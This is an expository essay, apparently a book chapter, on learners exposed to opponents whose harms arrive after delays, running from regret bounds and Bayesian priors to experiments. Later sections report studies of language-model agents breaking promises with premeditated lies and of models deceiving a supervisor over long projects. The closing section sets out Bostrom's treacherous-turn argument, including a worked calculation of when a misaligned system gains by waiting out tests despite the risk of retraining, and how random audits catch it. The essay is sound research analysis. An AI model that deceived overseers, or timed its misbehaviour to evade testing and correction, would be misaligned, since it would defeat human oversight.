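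Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect several learners at once while keeping each one's swap regret low. In every round, all the learners compute the same Nash equilibrium of a game based on the history so far. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing its strategy alone. The learners then draw their actions independently. In an extended version, each learner also monitors its own payoffs and switches to an ordinary algorithm with low swap regret if the others appear to have abandoned the plan.

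Finding an equilibrium in every round takes a lot of computation in large games, and Collina and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general. In their proof, two learners play a game against each other while the optimizer looks at their current probabilities and bets on the change of action that would help one of them most. The optimizer wins whatever that change would have gained, so it profits whenever the learners are not at an equilibrium. Learners that could always keep its winnings near zero would therefore provide an efficient method for finding equilibria in any two-player game, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Finding an equilibrium is easy in small games, such as the one with 0 and 1.

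### What the cap doesn't limit

The cap limits the optimizer's gain, and V may already be bad for the learner. A seller that earns 0.8 from a buyer who values the item at 0.8 is within the cap, but the buyer gets nothing. The proof works for any optimizer payoffs, including payoffs that reward only harm to the learner. The game is then constant-sum, and the cap ensures that the learner gets about as much per round as it could guarantee itself in a single round. In the round-by-round version of the accept/refuse game, that guaranteed amount is a loss of 2.

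Like external regret, swap regret ignores how the opponent would have reacted to different actions, because a swap changes the learner's actions but leaves the opponent's behaviour as it was. Okumura shares Arora and colleagues' objection to this kind of comparison.

The extreme case is the opponent that punishes one opening move forever. Against it, the learner has zero swap regret and zero external regret, even though its expected loss grows in proportion to T.

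The cap therefore replaces only part of the short-range assumption. The opponent's choices may depend on the entire history, but the proof still requires each round's payoffs to depend only on that round's moves. A learner can be safe without knowing how far ahead an opponent plans to influence its beliefs, but it still needs to know how long its own actions can keep lowering its payoffs.

In the accept/refuse game, swap regret equals the number of refusals, as external regret does. A learner that keeps swap regret low must therefore accept in almost every round, however long the delay, even though accepting is the harmful action.

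## The view that the learner should model the other agents instead

A learner that doesn't know how long its actions can take to have effects could try to learn this too. It would keep a list of hypotheses about the other agents, including patient planners who delay a penalty for hundreds of rounds, and use the evidence to choose among them. Its prior would need to give long delays non-negligible probability, and its conclusions would depend a good deal on how that prior distributes probability across the hypotheses.

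### How much evidence a long delay needs

A prior over the delay d could give each delay a weight of 2^(−d), which halves with every extra round, or a weight proportional to 1/d². Both priors are soft and favour short delays, but the learner needs far more evidence to believe in a long delay under the first.

Evidence can be counted in bits. An observation gives a hypothesis one bit of support if it is twice as probable under that hypothesis as under the rival. The table shows roughly how many bits each prior asks for before a delay can compete with the shortest ones:

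| Delay | Weights of 2^(−d) | Weights proportional to 1/d² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 9 |
| 200 | 200 | 15 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 40 |

In the accept/refuse game with a delay of 200, a learner that accepts at random in half the rounds sees a penalty about half the time from round 201 on. The hypothesis that a penalty follows 200 rounds after each acceptance predicts every penalty with certainty, while the hypothesis that penalties fall at random gives each outcome a probability of one half. Each round therefore provides one bit of evidence, and the learner needs about 15 more rounds with one prior and 200 with the other. If a penalty instead followed 55% of acceptances and 45% of refusals, each round would provide only 0.007 bits, and the learner would need about 2,100 rounds with the first prior and about 27,700 with the second.

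If the learner gives a delay of d a weight of 1/d², doubling the delay adds only two bits to the evidence it needs, so when the link is clear it spends most of its time waiting for the consequence. With a hard horizon, no amount of evidence is enough for the learner to accept a link whose delay is longer than the horizon.

An opponent that knows the learner's prior will choose a delay to which the prior gives little weight. If the opponent can pick any delay from 1 to 1,000, at least one of them must have a probability of 1/1,000 or less. Equal weights are the learner's best defence, because the learner then needs about 10 bits whichever delay the opponent picks. If each delay d has a weight of 2^(−d), the opponent picks 1,000 and the learner needs 1,000 bits. If delays have no upper limit, the weights of any prior must shrink towards zero, so the opponent can always find a delay with as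 low a probability as it likes.

A soft assumption is better than a hard one only because evidence can correct it. When a harm strikes only once, the first evidence is the harm itself, so the learner has to act on its original weights. Suppose a learner has signed a contract that it thinks has a 1% chance of containing a hidden clause, which would cost it 3,000 once, after an unknown delay. After ten rounds without a loss, it can cancel for a fee of 1. A learner that gives a delay of d rounds a weight of 2^(−d) puts the chance that the loss is still to come at about 0.001%. Its expected loss is 0.03, so it keeps the contract. A learner with weights of 1/d² puts the chance at about 0.06% and its expected loss at 1.75, so it cancels. Neither has seen any evidence about delays longer than ten rounds. If the clause takes effect in round 200, the learner that kept the contract will find out that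 long delays exist only when it can no longer avoid the loss.

### Learning to predict a whole strategy

An opponent can also change its delay halfway through the game. If all the learner's hypotheses have the form "the delay is always d", none of them will then fit the record. A fuller prior covers the opponent's whole strategy, including any changes in delay.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that such a prior can work. In their infinitely repeated game, each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximizes its expected discounted payoff. If the players' beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others use, they eventually predict future play accurately, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. Beliefs are compatible if each player's prior gives the true strategies some positive probability,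 however small.

Even a tiny prior probability on the true strategy is enough, because it limits the learner's total forecasting error. If the prior gives the true strategy a weight of w, it gives any sequence of moves at least w times the probability that the true strategy gives it. The learner's total log loss can therefore exceed that of forecasts made from the true strategy by at most log₂(1/w) bits. If w is one in a million, that is about 20 bits. Against an opponent that follows a fixed rule, the learner can give the opponent's actual move a probability of one half or less in at most 20 rounds, however long the game lasts.

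The theorem guarantees accurate forecasts only of what actually happens, so a learner can predict every penalty and still not know that it could have prevented them. Suppose the learner in the original accept/refuse game considers two possible opponents. One waits twenty rounds after each acceptance and then takes 3. The other takes 3 in every round from round 21 on, whatever the learner does. If the learner always accepts, it sees the same penalties from both. Refusing once would show it, twenty rounds later, which opponent it faces, but it loses 1 by refusing if the penalties come regardless.

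For a learner with γ = 0.99, the test is worthwhile only if the learner thinks there is at least a 0.8% chance that refusing would stop the penalties. If it thinks the chance is lower, it keeps accepting and loses 2 a round, even though its prior gave the truth some probability and its forecasts are perfect. This is consistent with the claim about equilibrium, because "always accept" and "always take" form an equilibrium of the round-by-round game if the opponent gains from each penalty.

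### Why such priors are hard to find

The theorem provides no method for choosing a prior that gives weight to the truth. No prior can cover every opponent, because for any forecasting method, some possible opponent always does the opposite of what the method rates as more likely. A designer must therefore choose which strategies to give weight to. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that natural choices tend to fail because, in many games, if both players choose the best reply to the resulting beliefs, each ends up with a strategy that the other had ruled out completely.

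Nachbar (1996), the working paper behind the article, gives an example with Matching Pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Each player thinks the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss a fair coin every round, and gives each some probability. The best reply to these beliefs is to watch the other's first move and then act on it. That reply isn't one of the three strategies, so neither player has allowed for the other using it.

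Suppose both players open with heads. Player 1 now expects more heads and keeps showing heads to match, while player 2 also expects more heads and switches to tails. From round 2 on, player 1 loses every round. It has seen one head followed by only tails, which rules out both constant strategies, so even after a thousand losses in a row it is certain that its opponent is tossing a fair coin. Against a fair coin, heads is as good as tails, so player 1 has no reason to change.

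Adding more strategies to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the best reply becomes more complicated too. Nachbar proves this for every set that meets certain neutrality conditions, which include not depending on the payoffs, treating the players alike, and containing trivial variants of its strategies. If neither player has a weakly dominant action (one that is never worse than the alternatives) and both are impatient enough, the players cannot hold beliefs that let them learn to predict every strategy in the set and also find their best replies inside it. In Matching Pennies, this is true however patient they are.

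One such set contains all the strategies that depend on at most the last 20 rounds. A learner that considers every strategy in this set possible has to use older history to work out which one it is facing, so its memory is longer than 20 rounds. If its opponent is the same kind of learner, each has given the other a probability of zero. The same problem arises if the limit is raised to 200 rounds. This suggests that a designer can't assume both that every other agent has a short memory and that the other agents are like the learner.

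Nachbar claims only that caution alone can't rule out a failure to learn, not that failure is certain or even likely. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003) extends the result to more general conditions on beliefs. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) reaches a stronger conclusion for some very simple games in which players have incomplete information. In those games, rational players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately.

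Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar asks for too much, because players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in the set. With this weaker requirement, Bayesian learning of equilibrium is possible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. In a coordination game, though, both sides want their actions to fit together, so an opponent has less reason to plan a delayed harm than in most other games.

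### A class that contains its own best responders

The learner needs a set of strategies that includes a best reply to any belief about an opponent who also plays from that set. Small examples are easy to find, such as the strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperate until some round t or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. Whatever a player believes about an opponent from this set, one of its best replies is also in the set. This is no longer true if the designer adds tit-for-tat.

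Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, construct a set with this property that contains every strategy a computer program can carry out. The set therefore includes opponents with any programmable delay, even one that changes during the game. It also contains the best replies of Bayesian agents whose priors cover the set.

Modelling the other agents is difficult because each agent's best reply depends on its predictions of the others, whose replies depend on their predictions of it. Leike and colleagues solve this problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that all the agents can consult. It answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even when the program consults the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

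Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither output is more likely and the random answer is consistent with the oracle's rules. An opponent that tries to do the opposite of every forecast therefore, in effect, tosses coins. An agent chooses between two actions by querying the oracle about which has the higher expected value, so its best reply is also a program with access to the oracle and belongs to the set.

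The Solomonoff prior fits this construction. It gives a program a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the number of bits in its shortest description. Writing the number 200 into a program takes 8 bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends, so this prior treats long delays much more like the 1/d² prior than like the 2^(−d) prior. By the earlier calculation, an opponent whose fixed rule takes 100 bits to describe can reduce the learner to guessing in at most about 100 rounds. But those rounds may come at any time, because a rule like "do nothing until round 1,000,000, then punish every acceptance" is also short.

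In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), two of whom also co-wrote the 2016 paper, report that the earlier paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply a proof for repeated games that the players know, showing that Bayesian players with a suitable prior over the set eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, their play eventually looks like tosses of two fair coins, so neither player keeps losing every round as in Nachbar's example.

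No real opponent shares an oracle with the learner. A computer can approximate an oracle, with answers that get closer to the right ones as it runs longer, but there is no way to tell when they are close enough. The convergence theorems also don't bound how long convergence takes. Finally, the agents discount future rewards, so an impatient agent would still accept in the accept/refuse game.

The guarantee is weaker if the players don't know which game they are playing. Bayesian agents may then never try the actions from which they would learn this. Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. The probability that such an agent is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1.

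That standard compares the agent with the best it could still do given what has already happened. An agent that provokes a grim-trigger opponent by defecting once as a test still counts as optimal if it then defects in every round. Even without such a mistake, equilibrium can be a poor result. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that two agents of this kind need not learn to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

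### Leading a learner that reasons well

A learner can predict its opponent correctly, reply in the best way each round, and still end up where the opponent wants it. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, shows this with a game that can stand for two firms choosing how much to produce. The first firm's payoff comes first:

| | Second firm: low | Second firm: normal |
|---|---|---|
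| First firm: normal | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| First firm: high | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

In a single round, the first firm always does better with normal output, so in equilibrium both firms produce the normal amount and earn 13 each. But if the first firm produces the high amount every time, the second does best by cutting back to the low amount. The first firm then earns 15 and the second earns 7.

Whether the first firm gains by teaching the second to cut back depends on how much it values later earnings. Until the second firm cuts back, the first earns 9 a round, 4 less than in equilibrium. Afterwards it earns 2 more than in equilibrium. If the second firm takes 50 rounds to learn, the first gives up 200 and needs another 100 rounds to recover it. With discounting, it gains overall only if its discount factor γ is above about 0.992.

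Schipper's main theorem concerns learning rules that use the learner's own payoffs and the opponent's moves but not the opponent's payoffs. Suppose such a rule finds an equilibrium in every game that has one without randomization. Schipper proves that a teacher facing a learner who uses the rule can do better, on average across those games, than by using the rule itself. The teacher secures at least what it could earn by openly committing to one action, and it does so by behaving as if its payoffs were different. In the example, it acts like a firm that prefers high output.

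An opponent can manipulate Bayesian learners in the same way if they are unsure what the opponent wants. If a second firm thinks its rival may prefer high output, it will treat constant high output as evidence of that preference. Schipper argues that rational learning allows strategic teaching and that patience makes teaching easier. He also warns that the opportunity to teach depends on the learner's prior, and that his general theorem may not extend to patient rational learners.

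The second firm is right to expect more high output, but it may be wrong about what would happen if it kept producing the normal amount. Doing so against high output costs it only 1 a round, while the first firm earns 4 less than in equilibrium. A learner that recognized a planner with limited patience might therefore keep its output normal and wait for the planner to give up. To do this, it would need to model the planner's goals and patience as well as its moves.

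### The cost of long histories

When two players have two actions each, a round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) possible ten-round histories and about 1.1 trillion twenty-round histories. If a learner separately estimates how the opponent responds to each ten-round history, it needs about 25 visits to each one to estimate a probability to within about 0.1, which takes at least 26 million rounds. If only the last round matters, there are four histories, and 100 rounds could be enough. Liu and colleagues' bound grows with the learner's window for the same reason.

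An opponent with a fixed response to each ten-round history follows one of 2^(1,048,576) possible rules. A learner whose prior treats them all as equally likely needs about a million bits of evidence to identify the rule, one for each history. With the Solomonoff prior, the learner needs far less evidence if the rule is simple, but no program can compute that prior's weights exactly, and even a rough approximation requires searching an enormous number of programs.

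Defenders of short horizons can reply that a rich model with too little data does worse than a crude one, the same argument that supports short horizons as a form of regularization. A learner that looks for long-range plots may also find some that don't exist. Suppose losses occur at random in half the rounds, regardless of the learner's choices. For each possible delay, the learner counts how often the losses fit a pattern of punishment, with a loss after each acceptance and none after each refusal. Over 100 rounds, any one delay fits about 50% of the time. The best of 10 delays will typically fit about 58% of the time, and the best of 1,000 about 66%. A learner that trusts the best fit will conclude that someone is punishing its acceptances, and may turn down safe offers.

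A careful prior keeps the learner from mistaking noise for a planner in this case. A fit of 66% over 100 rounds provides at most about 7.5 bits of evidence, while a prior with equal weights on 1,000 delays requires about 10. But requiring more evidence also gives a real planner more time before the learner detects it. If the designer lowers the requirement to detect planners sooner, the learner will also mistake noise for planners more often.

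A learner can't correct a mistaken suspicion that it never tests. Leike and colleagues describe a "dogmatic" prior, which makes an agent almost certain that it will get nothing forever if it departs from a particular policy. In their example, two agents play Matching Pennies for a reward of 1 or 0 without knowing what the game is. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and wins when the coins match. The other always shows heads and wins a third of the time. Either could win every round by changing its sequence, and both priors give some probability to the truth, but neither agent tries because it expects to get nothing afterward. In the second agent's place, a simple learner that compared the average payoffs of heads and tails would switch to tails and win two-thirds of the time.

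## Whether people and AI systems do delay consequences past a learner's horizon

A learner that guards against patient planners needs more data and raises more false alarms, so it matters how often real agents plan this way. Few experiments test this directly. To show deliberate delay, a study would need an agent that could have caused an effect sooner but waited because the learner would no longer connect the effect with its cause. In most studies, the agent only responds to what the learner does, or keeps up the same pressure until the learner gives in. Both behaviors can hurt a learner that judges each round separately, but neither requires the agent to plan for a benefit beyond the learner's horizon.

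### People who train their recommendation feeds

Recommendation algorithms learn from clicks, and their designers usually treat a click as a response to the item on the screen. That assumption is wrong if people also click to influence what they will see later, as a strategic buyer refuses a good price to get a lower one later.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each participant listened to songs the player chose at random, in two five-minute sessions. Half expected personalized recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the researchers wanted to learn what the general population likes.

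Participants who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and used the player's other controls 6.9 more times. They also spent about 18% less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to tell the algorithm more about their tastes. Among people who used music recommendations more than once a week, the promise of recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 among the rest. This is consistent with people who care more about future recommendations doing more to shape them.

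Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4, although the player chose songs the same way for both.

One result fits the planning explanation less well. People who expect recommendations should have responded more strongly to information about how the algorithm learns, because they have more reason to use it. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this, which they call surprising. Some participants may have just done what they thought the instructions asked for, but the researchers note that the promise of recommendations also changed behaviour the instructions never mentioned, such as clicks on the pause and back buttons.

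Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants ever try to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it in everyday life. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions and counted an average of 47% as clear cases of planning, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between sessions. Some people described using private browsing to keep a passing interest off their record. One left a playlist running for a day or two to change the recommendations, and another clicked "like" on videos they disliked to hide their preferences from YouTube.

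The experiment is therefore good evidence that people plan ahead over several minutes, and the survey suggests that some do over days. The survey doesn't show anyone delaying a harm. Most of these people wanted the algorithm to detect their signals at once, and only their own benefit came later.

### When a planning user helps the platform

Planning by users can even raise the platform's earnings. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models a platform that recommends horror films and comedies. The platform gains 1 from every click. The user gains 1 from clicking a film they like and loses 1 from clicking one they dislike. The platform considers three types of user, who click only on horror, only on comedy, or on both, and it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

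Suppose a platform has 100 horror films and 100 comedies, and a user likes 80 of the horror films and 10 of the comedies. If the user clicks on every film they like, the platform concludes that they enjoy both kinds and recommends each half the time. The user then clicks on 45 of every 100 recommendations. If the user ignores all comedies, the platform concludes that they want only horror, and they click on about 80 of every 100. Both sides gain about 35 clicks per 100 recommendations. The user gives up only the few comedies that the platform still recommends at random.

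The user has to plan because the platform's model is too rigid. It assigns zero probability to a horror fan clicking on a comedy, so one such click permanently rules out the correct description of the user. A hard assumption that consequences arrive soon has the same fault.

Cen and colleagues prove that in this example the platform always earns at least as much from a user who plans as from one who doesn't. The result depends on the platform and the user wanting similar things, so it wouldn't apply to the accept/refuse game.

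Even a helpful user can mislead the platform, however. The platform's records contain no sign that the user likes comedy. But if the platform changed its algorithm so that a comedy click no longer crowded out horror, the user would start watching comedies that its records gave no reason to recommend. The 2023 paper also shows that when users plan, a platform can earn less by adding more types of user to its model. A learner that models other agents more richly therefore can't assume that more hypotheses are always better.

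The model also casts doubt on Haghtalab and colleagues' defence of waiting before reacting, which relies on the other side discounting later payoffs. Cen and colleagues assume that users care about how a platform will treat them in the long run, but not much about when the change comes. Such users would keep planning however long the platform waited to use their data. Cen and colleagues suggest giving users less reason to plan, for example by offering a choice of algorithms or better ways to give feedback.

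### Rewards that arrive a few steps late

Experiments on game-playing programs show how much damage an attacker can do by briefly delaying a learner's rewards. Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an attacker who controls the scheduler, the software that decides when each computation runs. A self-driving car in training might calculate its reward from camera images, and an attacker could make that calculation finish late. The attacker can read the learner's memory and can delay, reorder or drop rewards, but can't change their size.

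The learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run value of each action. It played two Atari games, Pong and Breakout, and the attacker could delay each reward by at most eight steps. With normal training the network learned both games well. Under attack it scored nearly −21 in Pong, losing almost every point, and about zero in Breakout. Raising the maximum delay to 16 steps changed little, because eight steps had already prevented nearly all learning. The attack also made networks that already played well play badly.

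The delay in this attack is eight steps, well within the learner's effective horizon, which is 100 steps with a common discount factor of γ = 0.99. Even without the attack, a Pong player scores some time after the stroke that won the point, and the network can still learn because the ball's position on the screen connects the two. The attack breaks this connection, so the network attaches the late reward to whatever action it has just taken and to a screen that may show a different part of the game. A longer horizon wouldn't fix this, because the reward would still be recorded at the wrong time.

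Most of the damage did not require a plan, either. Sarkar and colleagues compared their attacker, itself a deep Q-network, with one that released stored rewards at random and one that delayed every reward by eight steps. All three kept the learner's score about equally low. The first part of the experiment therefore shows that the learner is fragile, and an ordinary timing fault could have had a similar effect.

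Planning mattered when the attack had to produce a particular result. In a second test, the goal was to teach the network to stay still in situations where a well-trained player would move. The designed attacks succeeded clearly more often than the random and fixed-delay ones, and their success rate rose during training. The attacker deliberately used delay against a learner, but the researchers had built it to do so and gave it access to all of the learner's information.

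A simple defence prevents rewards from arriving out of order, but in tests an attacker could still delay or drop rewards, which kept the score in Pong near −20. With the defence in place, the planned attack did noticeably better than a random one, so the defence made planning more valuable to the attacker while giving the learner little protection.

Corcoll and colleagues' later experiments with Crafter showed that late rewards can do similar damage without an attacker. Cascading eligibility traces could help against a fixed delay of eight steps, but not against an attacker who keeps changing the delay.

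### Lies that agents plan in advance

Language models can act as opponents, so researchers can observe directly whether they plan to mislead others. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five. Each group played one of six games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then chose its action after seeing all the announcements. The experiment covered 126 combinations of game and group, each repeated 20 times, and produced about 126,000 decisions.

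Shi and colleagues counted a promise as broken if an agent's action differed from the one it had announced, and called the breach premeditated if the agent's private plan had already named a different action from the announcement. The rate of broken promises depended heavily on the game. It was zero for Claude Opus 4.6 in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, and 98.6% for Llama-4-Maverick in a game where people enjoy a bar only if fewer than half of them go. In the conditions with the most broken promises, more than 90% were premeditated. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice, and only 4.5% of its broken promises in that game were premeditated.

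These lies were deliberate but not delayed. An agent planned and told each one within a single round, and everyone saw the result at the end of that round. In many conditions, agents broke their word more often at first than near the end, whereas an agent building up trust to exploit later would have done the reverse. The table shows how often agents broke their word in six of the 18 conditions in which all five agents used the same model.

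| Model and game | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 12–28% from the third round |
| GPT-5.2, Public Goods | 97–100% | 1% in the ninth |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Tragedy of the Commons | 95% | 41% by the end |
| Llama-4-Maverick, Weakest Link | 72% | 10% by the end |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 33–38% by the fifth |

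Broken promises became more common only in the last of these. Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 learned to let others bear the loss once they had shown they were willing to. If so, the model was responding to the other players and need not have planned the change from the start.

A high rate of broken promises doesn't always mean anyone is worse off. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Groups of Llama agents mostly announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They broke their word 98.4% of the time and earned 2.99 each, almost the 3.00 that full cooperation gives. GPT-5.2 groups broke their word about as often, but they ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.00.

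In mixed groups, a learner can fail even when consequences are immediate. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round in the Diner's Dilemma, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. It saw each result immediately, yet the gap lasted for all ten rounds. A longer horizon wouldn't have helped, because the agent had the evidence it needed after the first round.

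The set-up may also have encouraged lying. The researchers instructed agents to maximize their outcome, and asked them separately what they planned to do and what they would say. Considering the two questions side by side could have suggested lying to an agent that might not otherwise have thought of it. The researchers also acknowledge that a model's written plan may differ from whatever produces its behaviour, and they warn against using their figures as estimates for systems in ordinary use.

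### Bad advice that never stops

A learner can also give way because the other side keeps trying. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated this in a simplified New York City, where 150 "Blue" agents tried to reach destinations while 100 "Red" agents tried to talk them into passing billboards. The agents couldn't tell who was on which side. All of them used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and the researchers trained both sides further over ten generations.

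Blue agents' success rate at reaching their destinations rose from 46.0% to 57.3%, but they remained easy to divert. Even in the safest generation, 70.7% of them ended up at a billboard at some point, although they turned down more than 90% of suggestions to go to one when they first heard them.

The researchers then classified 1,500 journeys by simple rules. The most common failure was confusion under conflicting advice, in which an agent could no longer reconcile its own route with what others kept telling it. This happened in 525 journeys, 93.5% of which passed a billboard. The most common form of attack was repeated steering, which occurred in 673 journeys. A Blue agent that received advice from only one Red agent passed a billboard 56.6% of the time, compared with 94.8% after several contacts.

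Persistence alone can explain much of this pattern. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of rejecting each bad suggestion, it still has a 65% chance of accepting at least one out of ten, and an 88% chance of accepting at least one out of 20. The Red agents don't need to plan more than one suggestion ahead. The longer journeys may also exaggerate the effect, because an agent that travels further meets more people and passes more places that might have a billboard. The simulation counts every visit to a billboard, whatever led the agent there.

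Sinha and colleagues label a journey "delayed compromise" only if the agent first resisted and later gave in, so their finding that all 155 of these journeys ended at a billboard follows from the definition. On average, a Blue agent that accepted bad advice did so 1.35 turns after its first contact with a Red agent. That delay is too short to suggest a long plan, and nothing indicates that the Red agents held anything back until the Blue agents were no longer attentive.

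The simulation is more useful as a warning about short tests. Among agents that rejected their first bad suggestion, 84.6% were still eventually diverted. An evaluator who tested each agent with one suggestion would have rated most of them as safe. The agents weren't pretending to resist, so a short test can mislead even if the system has no plan.

### Deception over a long project

The study closest to the question of delay follows AI systems through a whole project. In *LH-DECEPTION*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model play a consultant to a start-up through 14 connected tasks, from estimating the size of the market to writing a launch plan. A second model acted as its supervisor and could send work back, with at most three attempts per task, so a project could contain at most 42 exchanges. Random events put the consultant under pressure, such as investors threatening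 to withdraw unless they got a report in two weeks.

After each project, a third model read the full record and flagged every exchange in which the consultant appeared to have deceived the supervisor. The researchers ran 20 projects with each of 11 models released between November 2024 and August 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, with 21.4% of exchanges flagged. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, o4-mini and DeepSeek V3.1 were between 24% and 34%, and o3 was at 41.4%. The rates for Qwen3-235B, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b ranged from 58% to 76%, and DeepSeek V3-0324 had the highest, at 79.3%.

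Most of this deception was fabrication, such as invented evidence. In the two models the researchers studied more closely, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.1, it became more common as pressure rose from low to high. This suggests the models were reacting to an immediate problem. Deception was also associated with low trust. DeepSeek V3-0324 scored below −0.75 on a trust scale from −1 to 1. A system that was waiting for a better moment to deceive would have kept the supervisor's trust high until then.

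Xu and colleagues also compared what an auditor found when it saw only the step right after each event with what it found when it could read the whole project up to that point. With the longer record, the auditor found 7.1% more cases of deception, and up to 12.6% of these extra cases were subtle omissions or misrepresentations that came several turns after the event.

Judging by the researchers' figures, a short check seems to miss a small part of strategic deception, although they conclude that it misses a substantial part. For every 1,000 cases the short check finds, the long one finds 1,071, and at most nine of the extra 71 are delayed or subtle, which is less than 1% of all cases. Some of the extra cases may be mistakes, because an auditor with more text to compare has more chances to find an apparent contradiction.

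Even those nine cases don't show a deliberate delay. The researchers measured the gap between the pressure and the deception, while a learner's horizon concerns the gap between an action and its effect. A consultant might mislead the supervisor several turns after an event because the problem first comes up in a later task.

The researchers also describe "chains of deception", in which a small departure from the instructions grows over several steps until the model invents information. In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the round when it cited a document. The model kept getting this wrong and then claimed to have learned the requirement. This failure built up over time, much like the confusion in the city simulation, and the supervisor had noticed it from the beginning.

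GPT-4o deceived the supervisor in 63.7% of exchanges here, compared with 29.3% of cases on an earlier single-question benchmark. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways besides length, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from the longer interaction. All of these experiments, including the one with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, predate newer and more capable models. The rates describe particular models under particular instructions and may be too high or too low for current systems.

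### A system that waits for its overseers to stop looking

The worry is most serious when the learners are the people who design and test AI systems. They watch a system for a limited time and then decide how much freedom to give it, assuming that their tests would show if it were dangerous. Their horizon is the length of the test, and a capable system might be able to work out roughly when the test will end.

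The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called the result a treacherous turn. Suppose a system has goals its overseers would object to, understands that they will change it or shut it down if they find out, and cares about what happens after the test. Its best plan is then to behave well while it is weak and closely watched, and to pursue its own goals once nobody can stop it. A system with good intentions would also behave well during the test, so the overseers can't tell the two apart by watching.

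Passing a long test can nearly rule out that a system is careless, but it can't distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one that waits until the test is over. Suppose the overseers initially give a 90% probability to a system being safe, 9% to its being careless, and 1% to its being dangerous but patient. A careless system misbehaves in 1% of rounds, while a patient one never does so during the test. By Bayes' rule, after 1,000 rounds without a problem, the probability that the system is careless falls below 0.001%, while the probability that it is safe rises to 98.9% and that it is patient to 1.1%. Another million rounds would leave these figures almost unchanged.

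The overseers are in the same position as the learner in the impossibility theorem, for whom a harmless environment and a narrowly avoided trap produced the same record. Their one advantage is that they can decide when the test ends, or whether it ends at all. If they keep checking a random 10% of the system's actions after release, a system that misbehaves 50 times has only a 0.5% chance of avoiding every check, while one that misbehaves once has a 90% chance. Random checks therefore work well against harm that takes many steps but poorly against a single irreversible act.

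Waiting is also risky for the system, because its developers may retrain or replace it before it acts. Suppose it has a 5% chance of getting what it wants if it acts now and a 50% chance if it waits a year. Waiting is better only if it has more than a 10% chance of lasting the year with its goals unchanged. If the daily risk of being retrained or replaced is 0.1%, that chance is 69%, and the system does better to wait. If the daily risk is 1%, the chance is 2.6%, and it does better to act at once, despite the low chance of success. Frequent replacement could therefore make a system misbehave earlier, while overseers can still deal with it, unless the replacements share its goals.

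Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-term planning apply only partly to a system that waits, because it just has to keep its goal, behave well for now, and recognize an opportunity when one comes.

### How far the evidence supports the argument

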